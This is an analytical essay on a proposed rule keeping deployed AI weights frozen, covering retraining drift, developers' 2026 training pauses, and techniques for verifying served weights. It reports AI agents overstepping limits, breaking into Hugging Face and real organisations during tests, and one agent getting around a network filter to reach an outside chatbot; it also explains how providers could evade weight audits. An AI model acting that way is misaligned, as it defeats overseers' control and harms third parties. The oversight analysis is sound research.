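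The interval would probably not have helped with GPT-4o. Willison (2025) counted five major updates to ChatGPT's version of the model since its launch, so they came months rather than hours apart. The interval could also have delayed the fix, unless the law allowed a company to restore an earlier checkpoint at any time. It would have to apply to the product as a whole. Otherwise a company could run 30 variants side by side, update each monthly and release something new every day.

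Mandatory tests for each version would catch a company that swaps models without checking them. Composer's cycle already includes tests, so Cursor might need to change very little to comply. Automated tests that finish within an hour would barely slow it down, but a week of testing by human experts would force it to wait at least a week between versions. GPT-4o passed its main tests, so requiring them would have changed nothing. Expert testers would have needed the power to stop the release.

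The law would also have to require comparison with a fixed version, like the one Imvaria made for Fibresolve, because small losses add up faster at Cursor's pace. If the refusal rate for malware requests fell by 0.1 percentage points with each Composer checkpoint, a drop too small for a normal test to detect, it would fall by 14.4 points over 144 checkpoints.

The remaining option, banning training on live usage, comes closest to the purpose of a frozen-weights rule. It would forbid Cursor's retraining cycle at any speed and would have kept the thumbs-up signal out of GPT-4o's training. It might not have entirely prevented GPT-4o's flattery, because that update contained other changes.

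Such a ban would still leave ways to learn from users. Cursor's staff could read complaints and write training tasks that imitate the problems users describe. A company could also train ten checkpoints on licensed data, give each to a tenth of its customers and keep the one they liked best. It would not have trained on any customer conversations, but users' reactions would have determined which weights it kept. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict A/B testing, which companies also use to find out whether an update is any good.

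The ban on live data seems the best of the three for stopping drift, but it is the hardest to check from outside, because an observer may be able to tell that a model changed on a given day but not what data changed it.

### What an inspector could find in the pipeline

Ordinary engineering produces much of the evidence an inspector would need. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor trained the model in simulated coding sessions before release. Cursor's system saved the weights at each step and labelled scored samples with the version of the model that produced them. If Cursor keeps similar records when it retrains on users, an inspector could trace a checkpoint back to the conversations used to train it. The same records would show whether Cursor had trained on data from anyone who had switched on Privacy Mode, which customers cannot check for themselves.

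A checkpoint registry, meaning a dated list of every version and where the company served it, would show how often the weights changed. Cursor's training system already produces something similar. After each training step, it sends its inference machines only the differences from the previous weights. These compress to a few gigabytes, while the full model would take up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Each cluster of machines rebuilds the current model from this chain of differences. An inspector with a starting checkpoint and the complete chain could do the same to recover the exact weights from any step and test them again. An outsider can test only the version running now, which may be replaced within hours.

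Test results would show which checkpoints failed and whether the company released any of them anyway. The inspector should ask for written comments as well as scores, because at OpenAI the warning came from testers' impressions while the scores looked good. A rollback record would show when staff first noticed a problem, who decided to withdraw the model and how long that took. In the GPT-4o episode, outsiders saw only the release, several days of complaints and an announcement.

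The company keeps these records itself, so it could cheat by leaving a second pipeline out of them. An inspector would therefore have to compare the registry with the weights actually used to serve customers, through outside tests of the served model or direct access to the machines. The company would also have to keep the logs long enough for an inspector to read them. That conflicts with promises to users, because logs that prove where an update came from contain users' prompts and source code. Cursor's privacy terms already call for some of its inference providers to delete stored inputs and outputs after use.

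## Anthropic and OpenAI: how far developers hold back on their own

An inspector who works from a company's own logs depends partly on that company's honesty, so it matters how much restraint the large developers show when no law requires it. As of December 2026, no large developer appears to have publicly pledged to keep the weights of its deployed models frozen, or said it would refuse to sell a model that learns by updating its weights during deployment.

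### Predictions and products

People at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have mostly described continual learning as a problem they expect to solve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither remark commits Anthropic to changing weights, since a very good system of notes might also count as a solution.

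Amodei sounded more cautious in a February 2026 conversation with the columnist Ross Douthat. He said that Anthropic deployed its agents with fixed weights, and that this had made it easier to keep them aligned (acting on the values their developers intended). He doubted that continual learning was necessary and wondered whether leaving it out might be a way to make AI safe. He was sceptical that countries could agree by treaty to take one technical path over another, but thought the idea was at least not "dead on arrival". For the head of a large developer, this is unusually close to endorsing a frozen-weights rule, but his remarks do not bind Anthropic.

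That month he also discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel whether continual learning is necessary. One alternative he has raised is a longer context window, which lets a model take in more text at once.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's memory products work with text. Claude seems to remember a user because Anthropic stores information from earlier chats in a separate database that the model can access, as Transformer explains. Google lets business customers train adapters for its Gemini models, while OpenAI is closing its similar service. Google's researchers have also published a design called Titans, in which the main model stays fixed but a small memory module changes its own weights whenever it receives surprising input. Whether a frozen-weights rule would forbid Titans depends on whether the operator saves the module's new weights when the session ends.

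The large developers freeze each version they serve, but they do this out of habit, and they can still learn from users between versions. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings and Cursor retrained Composer every few hours, and neither company broke a promise by doing so.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once made a firm promise about training, and what happened to that promise gives some idea of how one about frozen weights would fare. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set out the protections each level required. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to reach a level before the protections were ready, it would pause training more powerful models until those protections were in place.

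Until version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind while less careful ones carry on, leaving the world no safer and the careful company with less influence. But the same argument would apply to a voluntary promise to keep weights frozen. Once a rival started selling an assistant that learned during use, customers would begin to leave, and a promise conditional on what competitors do would lapse at that point.

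### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their training during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then imposed a two-week halt on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the largest run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the break-in, but the account of what OpenAI stopped and restarted comes from OpenAI.

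That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises, so the pause applied to only some of its training.

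OpenAI's second pause was much wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to the September incident, whereas the Associated Press tied it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so it would decide for itself when to end the pause.

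In the most recent case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the new model's alignment. Anthropic is also moving technical staff to safety work and has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

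Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is too little to count as a significant lead, version 3.0 of the scaling policy would not have required Anthropic to wait, but Anthropic did. It had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons, but it counts a little against the idea that investors will never tolerate restraint.

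These episodes suggest that a large developer can stop particular kinds of training at short notice, and so could comply with a frozen-weights rule if it wanted to. They are poor evidence that it would comply for long. Companies chose when to end the August pauses, and the November delay runs for weeks, whereas a frozen-weights rule would have to hold for as long as a model was in use.

A pause in pretraining also doesn't restrict the later stages of training, so a company could follow Anthropic's delay exactly and still retrain its existing product every night on the day's conversations. Customers could not easily tell whether a delay was real, because a company that is quietly pretraining a new model looks much the same from outside as one that isn't. But a company can give outsiders more access, as Anthropic did when it let METR review internal data and interview staff. METR used this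 access to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outsider with the same access could probably confirm that a large training run had not started, but would find it harder to confirm that nobody had made a small adapter.

Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". According to WPXI, he wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would restrain dangerous models whether or not they learn during deployment, and would let developers update models below the thresholds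 as often as they liked.

### What the Aether researchers expect

The most detailed forecast of what developers will do comes from Rohan Subramani and other researchers in the group Aether, whose 2026 series includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*. They consider it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly release agents whose updates are both unbounded and opaque, meaning that nobody can read what the model has learned. They expect the risks to deter companies, particularly if agents with readable memories can already do most office work.

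The researchers expect that a developer might keep a freely updating agent for its own staff and offer it to a few trusted outside partners with difficult research problems. The public would get frequent snapshots of this agent, each released after the developer had finished testing it and able to take over its predecessor's work. The researchers are unsure how likely this is. It also assumes that regulators do not object to a wide gap between internal and public models, and that open-source developers do not force the companies to abandon this approach.

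The assumption about open-source developers looks fragile, since the researchers themselves expect these developers to release agents that update without limits. If those agents proved much more capable than the restrained ones, companies would have a reason to sell unrestrained agents too. Anthropic's scaling policy is an earlier example of restraint that depends on competitors, since the company kept its pause only for cases in which it was well ahead.

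Companies could also take a middle course between freezing the weights and letting them drift freely. The Aether post describes a hypothetical developer that gives an updating model a little "character training" each day before putting it back into service, on a schedule like Cursor's. Character training teaches a model which values and manners to keep. A company that did this would be showing restraint, but it would still be breaking a frozen-weights rule every day.

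### Whether notes can replace new weights

Much of the forecast depends on text memory being good enough. HunterJay defends this premise in *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and is fairly confident that context and notes can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes.

In the proposed system, a model works on a task and collects perhaps a dozen novels' worth of information in its context window. When it finishes, it writes a few short memories, such as a note that the company prefers to communicate in German, and longer documentation of what it did and learned. The memories go into the context window of every later session. The documentation stays on disk, where the model looks things up as needed.

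Space is limited, but HunterJay shows with invented figures that it need not run out quickly. Take a context window of 1 million tokens, half of it reserved for the task in hand, and a model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each:

(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the developer may have released a better model, which is given the notes and compresses them. A model that wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total would last 500 days. The notes carry the lessons of a particular job from one version to the next, while general intelligence improves through ordinary training of the next version.

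HunterJay admits that current models are not very good at writing notes for later copies of themselves. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and guess how that copy will react to the note. Some models bring up an irrelevant memory in every conversation. HunterJay suggests training models directly to write better notes. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and later copies would use those notes while attempting other tasks. The first copy would be rewarded according to how well the later copies did, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but about one in ten would be quite different, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. HunterJay has not tested the scheme.

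Text also has commercial advantages over weight updates. Even a month's record of one firm's work is very little data for fine-tuning, and training on it can make the model lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A firm with its own altered weights would have to repeat the training whenever a better base model came out, but it could give the new model a folder of notes the same day. Knoche suggests in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that engineers may be able to build useful learners without weight updates, just as they built aeroplanes without flapping wings.

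Steven Byrnes thinks this framing leaves out most of what learning is. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he separates keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old would need to become a leading expert, and that no context window would turn GPT-2, an early and weak language model, into GPT-5. He is also sure that a model given a textbook from an entirely unfamiliar science in its context window could not understand the field well enough to criticise it and build on it.

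A defender of text memory might reply that language models, trained on a vast amount of writing by people who were learning, may have picked up how to learn from experience without changing their weights. Byrnes answers with the example of the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games by changing its weights as it played. If someone trained a language-model-style network to predict the program's moves over a million steps of improvement and then froze the network, the frozen copy could keep improving as the original did only by reproducing the effect of the weight changes with the temporary values it computes while running. An imaginary computer with unlimited power could find a copy that does this. Training a real network can find only the closest imitation its design allows, and Byrnes sees no reason why that imitation should include another complete learning algorithm.

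He concedes that frozen models can imitate a small number of learning steps, and he thinks they do well at imitating a person who has already spent a month on an introductory mathematics course. But he thinks they cannot imitate the process by which that person learned the material, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work on a field nobody has written about.

A reader asked in the comments whether a frozen model that saves facts in a database, such as a user's favourite colour, counts as a continual learner. Byrnes replied that this was not what he meant by "real" continual learning and that others could call it what they liked. The reader objected that such a database might eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks not yet written, and that it seemed arbitrary not to call this learning. The objection has some force for a company choosing a product, because customers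 pay for results and will not mind how the system got them.

Neither writer reports an experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same six months of work, have the first keep notes, train an adapter for the second, and then compare both on new problems. Until someone does this at scale, both cases rest on argument and everyday experience. The two writers also have different work in mind. HunterJay is thinking of an assistant that answers a company's phones or maintains its software, while Byrnes is thinking of a research community that invents new sciences over a century. Text memory could easily be enough for the assistant's work but not for the research community's.

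Byrnes's position is also a weaker argument against a ban than it first appears. He believes that language models cannot do open-ended learning, and says that if he is wrong, they would need continual weight updates to do it. If he is right, a ban on updating their weights would do little to hold back new sciences, because updating would not produce them. The ban would hold back much more if language models can do open-ended learning but need weight updates for it.

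HunterJay's position poses a problem for the ban, because notes are enough only while a more intelligent model arrives every few months to use them. A rule that allowed a new version every 30 days would preserve this arrangement, but one that allowed a single version a year would not. HunterJay also concedes that if the gap between versions shrank to an hour, and each hour's lessons were trained into the next copy, the result would be the same as continual learning.

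### Learning inside the company

If weight updates prove useful mainly for hard research, AI companies will want them most. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to the Aether series, names AI research as the work companies would most like agents to do better. Human researchers improve over years of reading, failing and trying again. Agents collectively gather such experience much faster, but nothing so far has turned it into the judgement of a capable human with years of practice. The introduction says there is a strong case that parts of this judgement require weight updates, and it warns that agents that learn only through text might be outcompeted.

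A frozen-weights rule written for public products would not cover an agent used only by its developer's staff. Customers would buy fixed, tested snapshots while the original kept learning from the company's own code and experiments. Outsiders could not query the original, so they would lack even the weak evidence that a change in behaviour provides. It might also be the most consequential model to exempt, since it would be helping to build its successors.

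Anthropic has begun to restrain internal use in other ways. It has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and it will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on future ones, CNA reports. Amodei presents the waiting period as a speed limit on self-improving AI. But the limit depends on training having an end. If an agent learned every night, Anthropic would have to decide whether each morning's weights counted as a new model. If they did, the 14-day wait would restart every day, and the agent could never do the research it was built for. Otherwise, the company could wait once and then let the agent change indefinitely.

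A law could close this gap by treating internal use as deployment. Amodei's proposals would partly do this. He wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use internally, according to Scripps News, and he wants evaluators inside the companies with what he calls "employee-like access". An evaluator with that access could save a copy of the agent's weights on Monday and compare it with the weights running on Friday. If they differed, the evaluator could check the training logs to see whether the data came from the agent's own work, provided the company had kept the logs and shared all of them.

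## Llama on other companies' servers: testing whether served weights are the declared ones

An evaluator inside a company can compare saved copies of the weights. A customer sees only the model's answers, but these depend on the weights, so a customer using an open-weight model can compare its answers with those of the published original. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and other companies sell access to copies that run on their own servers. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 of these services, run by nine companies, and found that eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's weights (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024).

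### Comparing two piles of answers

A language model picks each word partly at random, so two honest copies of one model will usually answer the same question in different words. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of answers. In their main task the auditor takes 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia to continue, and collects about ten answers per prompt from the published weights and ten from the service. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is, apart from a scaling factor,

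MMD = (average similarity within the reference pile) + (average similarity within the service's pile) − 2 × (average similarity between the piles)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 10. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

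To check whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle all the answers together, deal them into two new piles, recompute the MMD and repeat this many times. If the original piles have a larger MMD than 95 per cent of the shuffled pairs, the test flags the service. An honest service then has a 5 per cent chance of being flagged.

The power of a test is the chance that it flags a model that differs from the declared one. In simulations with compressed and watermarked versions of five open models, the median power was 77.4 per cent. A watermark nudges the choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. Power was much lower for the mildest change, rounding the weights to 16 bits. The test distinguished Llama 3 from its successor Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion weights, 76 per cent of the time.

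Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 examples. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when they trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. An auditor enforcing a frozen-weights rule may therefore not need to guess what the provider trained on.

For the commercial services they used a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful to Meta's release. They ran each test ten times and failed a service only if at least half the runs flagged it. All four of Perplexity's services failed, along with three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's copy of the smallest Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Every service from Together AI passed. The paper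 discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that the company did not see the results before publication. Each test cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive service.

### Watching one service over time

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic holds the weights of their main models, so an auditor has to compare each service's current answers with its earlier ones. The auditor has to repeat this test for as long as the service runs, so small costs and occasional errors add up. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

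Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a far cheaper way to monitor models in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It uses the log probabilities that some services report for a model's few most likely next tokens. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and checks whether the average log probabilities have changed. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the test from *Model Equality Testing*. They tried both methods on deliberately small changes to five open models and compared them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The log probability method scored 0.915 and the older test 0.670.

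The new method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but all the methods struggled with adapters. In one small model, a single adapter step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a single step of full fine-tuning, and after 256 steps the difference was still 250-fold. But the largest adapter run in this benchmark used only 512 conversations, so an adapter trained on 100 million tokens, like the $80 example, should be easier to detect. If a company trained a little every night, the changes would be harder to detect from one day to the next, so an auditor would do better to compare each night's model with one from months earlier.

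Only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two first words are nearly tied as the most likely. With randomness turned off, most prompts always produce the same first word, but these prompts produce sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the two words still appears.

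The auditor asks five such prompts three times each. If both words are still equally likely, one prompt has a 25 per cent chance of giving the same word all three times, but all five will do so only about once in a thousand checks. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. A search of 131 commercial services found at least one suitable prompt for about three quarters of them.

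A very sensitive test also reacts to harmless differences. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers choose their own settings for randomness, penalties for repeated words and default instructions, often without documenting them. When the company's researchers recalibrated *Model Equality Testing* to tolerate all of these settings, it lost all power to detect a provider that answered a tenth of 200 requests with a different model. Some of the eleven services that failed in 2024 may therefore have been running Meta's exact weights with unusual settings.

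API-TAIL's own method measures how improbable each answer is under the declared model, compared with that model's normal output. It then adjusts for shifts common to all the answers, which a provider's settings tend to cause, and counts the answers that remain very unusual. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, the method caught a one-tenth substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

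One of the three exceptions matters for a frozen-weights rule. The method never caught a one-tenth substitution when the stand-in was the model's previous release, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The researchers did not test fine-tuned copies, but a lightly retrained model would probably resemble the original more closely than the previous release does.

### Why a difference does not prove training

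A service's answers can change for many reasons other than learning. Providers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes its output. New chips and software do arithmetic in a different order and round differently. Someone may also edit the hidden instructions, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in three incidents in 2025. That year a software fault at Anthropic degraded the answers to up to 16 per cent of requests to one of its Claude models, and the company took weeks to notice.

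Chauvin and colleagues state that log probabilities cannot distinguish a model update from an infrastructure change. They monitored 189 services for more than four months, found 37 suspected changes, and asked some of the providers about them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The text-only method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together had redirected customers from one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. A frozen-weights rule would allow an announced replacement like this.

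*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and similarly found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to establish that a company was serving the model it had evaluated.

Each Llama service runs under a provider's name, so an outsider can easily tell which company is responsible, but not what that company did to the weights. Outside tests are most useful for flagging that the served weights may not be the declared ones. They have already been run on commercial services from OpenAI and xAI, and they need no permission from the provider, though they are reliable only if the provider treats test requests like any others. A flagged discrepancy gives an inspector a date and a reason to ask for records, and what happens next depends on the provider's cooperation.

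### Rerunning the answers

The most direct cooperative check is to repeat the computation. The provider logs prompts and answers, and a verifier who holds the declared weights reruns a sample. Exact repetition usually fails, because small rounding differences can change which word the model picks, and the answers then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-weight model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even with randomness turned off.

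Their solution starts from the fact that the "random" choice of words comes from a formula with a starting number, or seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the same random numbers g. The model gives each possible token a score ℓ, and the software picks the token with the highest ℓ + T × g, where T sets how much randomness to allow. The verifier feeds the logged answer through the declared model, works out at each position which token it would have picked, and computes

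gap = (ℓ + T × g for the verifier's token) − (ℓ + T × g for the provider's token)

The gap is zero when the two tokens match, as they did more than 98 per cent of the time for honest providers. If the verifier's token scores 9.1 and the provider's 9.0, rounding could easily explain the difference. A gap of 4 is much harder to explain by rounding, and so is a long run of small gaps whose average is higher than honest providers produce.

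This method used 300 tokens of output to detect a model compressed to four bits per weight, with an AUC above 0.999 when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent. Detecting subtler rounding in the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version, in which the provider saves a short numerical summary of the model's internal state, needed only two tokens to detect four-bit compression. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, and mixing different chips and software made the smallest deviations in that model hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues ran nine configurations of each model, none of which used fine-tuned weights. An adapter big enough to change a product's behaviour would probably be easier to detect than a rounding difference, but they did not measure this.

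Rerunning is cheap. Reading an existing answer takes about two operations per weight per token, so checking 5,000 tokens from a 70-billion-weight model takes

2 × 70 billion × 5,000 = 7 × 10¹⁴ operations

An H100 could do that arithmetic in about two seconds, though the verifier would need several chips to hold the model. Access is a bigger problem than computation. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but Anthropic closely guards Claude's, so in practice a verifier for Claude would have to work on the company's premises or on machines both sides trust. It would also need users' prompts and an assurance that the logs are complete.

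The check would be stricter if repeated computations gave exactly the same numbers. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that reproduces every bit of a computation, so two parties can settle a dispute by checking whether the results are equal. In *Vosti*, Lentz and Zhuo (2026) found that the deterministic modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, still gave different numbers under some conditions. Their own program gave identical results in every variation they tried, and it ran about as fast as vLLM when most of the work was generating answers. With software like this, an undeclared adapter that changed even one of the model's scores would cause a mismatch.

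### Hashes and signed hardware reports

A verifier can also use a hash to check the weights without holding them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A provider that publishes the hash of its tested checkpoint commits itself to those exact weights without revealing them.

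The verifier then needs to know which file the server loaded. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the program's code and signs a report of the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this could work for secret weights. The program that serves the model is open source, so anyone can check that it hashes the weights correctly. The signed report contains both the program's hash and the weights' hash, which the program supplies.

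Suppose a provider serves the 70-billion-weight model from the adapter example. On Monday it runs the base model alone. On Tuesday it loads an adapter beside it, trained on Monday's conversations. The base file has not changed, so its hash is the same on both days. A report containing only that hash would be accurate, and it would miss the forbidden update entirely. (If the provider had merged the adapter into the base weights, the hash would have changed.)

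Committing to the adapter file as well is still not enough. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, write the adapter's correction as

ΔW = (α / r) × BA

where r is the rank and α is a setting stored separately from the two matrices. With r = 16, raising α from 16 to 32 doubles the correction without changing a number in either matrix. Their approved identity therefore covers the base model, the adapter, the settings and the tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into tokens. A provider could combine them into a single commitment:

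H = hash( hash(base) + hash(adapter) + hash(tokenizer) + hash(settings) + hash(program) )

where "+" means writing the strings one after another. Tuesday's H would differ from Monday's. The commitment has to cover everything that affects the output, but a frozen-weights rule permits text memory, which differs from user to user and changes all the time. The provider could fix the program that reads the notes and leave the notes themselves outside H, as long as that program can use them only as text.

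*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a signed hash, computed only once at startup, that covers a base model and its adapter together. This works for an ordinary model, whose weights stay fixed while it runs. If a model trains some of its own layers while reading, as in the design by Tandon and colleagues, the startup hash would soon no longer match its weights. The verifier would have to confirm from the program's code that it discards the altered weights when the session ends.

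Li and colleagues built their system on Intel processors, and it rejected the modified programs and startup settings they tried. In 400 test dialogues, the protected service produced exactly the same tokens as an ordinary program running the same model. It took 0.94 per cent longer, but the ordinary program ran inside the same sealed area, so this figure leaves out any slowdown from the sealing. It also leaves out the slowdown from using a general-purpose processor instead of an AI chip. The rented machine reported that its security components were out of date, and the researchers had to relax their policy to accept it, so a regulator would have to decide whether to do the same.

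Nvidia's recent AI chips support attestation, so larger models can be attested without running on ordinary processors. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two major services for selling access to models, offered attested inference through its interface. Their customers could not request a signed report even if they knew which hash to expect.

The verifier needs only the approved hash, the serving program's code and the chip maker's public key, but it has to trust the chip maker and the sealed area's defences. It also has to know that customers' requests go to the machines that sign reports, which may require some monitoring of chips and data centres.

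### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can replace trust in the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider commits to its weights and then proves mathematically that a given answer came from them. The verifier can check the proof using only the commitment, the prompt and the answer, without seeing the weights or repeating the whole computation.

Producing these proofs takes far more work than producing the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. One proof took 388.3 seconds to generate and 2.36 seconds to check. For a 13-billion-weight Llama, Karvonen and colleagues cite a proof time of 803 seconds for each pass through the model. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

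Proofs have become faster since then. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proof times of 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, each for a single pass over a 512-token test passage. The larger model has 104 times as many weights, but its proof took only 8.3 times as long. An inspector could reasonably ask for a few such proofs a day. Attaching one to every answer from a service with millions of users is still infeasible.

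Several groups save effort by proving only part of the computation. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into layers so that many machines can work in parallel, with proofs of about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, though its measurements stop at networks about as wide as the smallest GPT-2. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers models up to 70 billion weights. The provider first commits to the intermediate results, and the verifier then picks a random sample of sections to check. If a model has M sections, b of them are wrong and the verifier checks s, the chance of missing every wrong one is

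q = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Take 80 sections and check 8. If only one section is wrong, the verifier will miss it 90 per cent of the time. If 40 are wrong, the chance of missing them all falls to about 0.3 per cent. An adapter usually makes corrections throughout the network, so a provider that had committed to the base model alone would have errors in almost every section, and sampling would work well. It would work badly against an edit to a single layer.

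Other methods give up more certainty for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that follows sampled paths through the network. It takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation and 12.44 milliseconds to verify one, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) audits selected layers and reports overheads below 1 per cent. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits randomly chosen requests against a committed model and addresses the problem of telling retrained weights from rounding differences. Different weights systematically shift the model's scores away from the committed model's, while lower-precision arithmetic only adds noise around them.

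None of these measurements comes from a frontier model serving the public. The largest model tested has 70 billion weights, far fewer than the trillion in the model on which Cursor's Composer 2 is built.

### Telling a forbidden update from a new version

All the cooperative checks compare the served model with a declared one. They can expose a provider that keeps one checkpoint on file and serves another, but they cannot show whether the declared checkpoint should exist. A company that retrained its model on customer data every night and published the new hash every morning would pass recomputation, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs. An outside test might detect the nightly change, but the change would look much like any other new release.

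A registry of approved hashes would help with part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency sign a list of the approved model, instructions and software before using them, and store the list in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. A regulator could keep a similar log of tested checkpoints and treat any other hash as a violation. With the method in *Attestable Audit*, sealed hardware could also run a safety benchmark on the secret weights and certify the score for that exact hash. Together these would enforce a rule that every version must pass tests before release. Compressed copies would need their own entries, because compression changes the stored numbers and therefore the hash.

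Enforcing a ban on learning from users also requires evidence of which data produced the weights, which a hash doesn't provide. For now that evidence has to come from pipeline records like Cursor's. *zkLLMPoT* is part of an attempt to replace such records with proofs of training, which would show that a checkpoint resulted from a particular dataset and procedure. Someone would still have to check the dataset for customer data.

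## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Tinker: training rented from a provider

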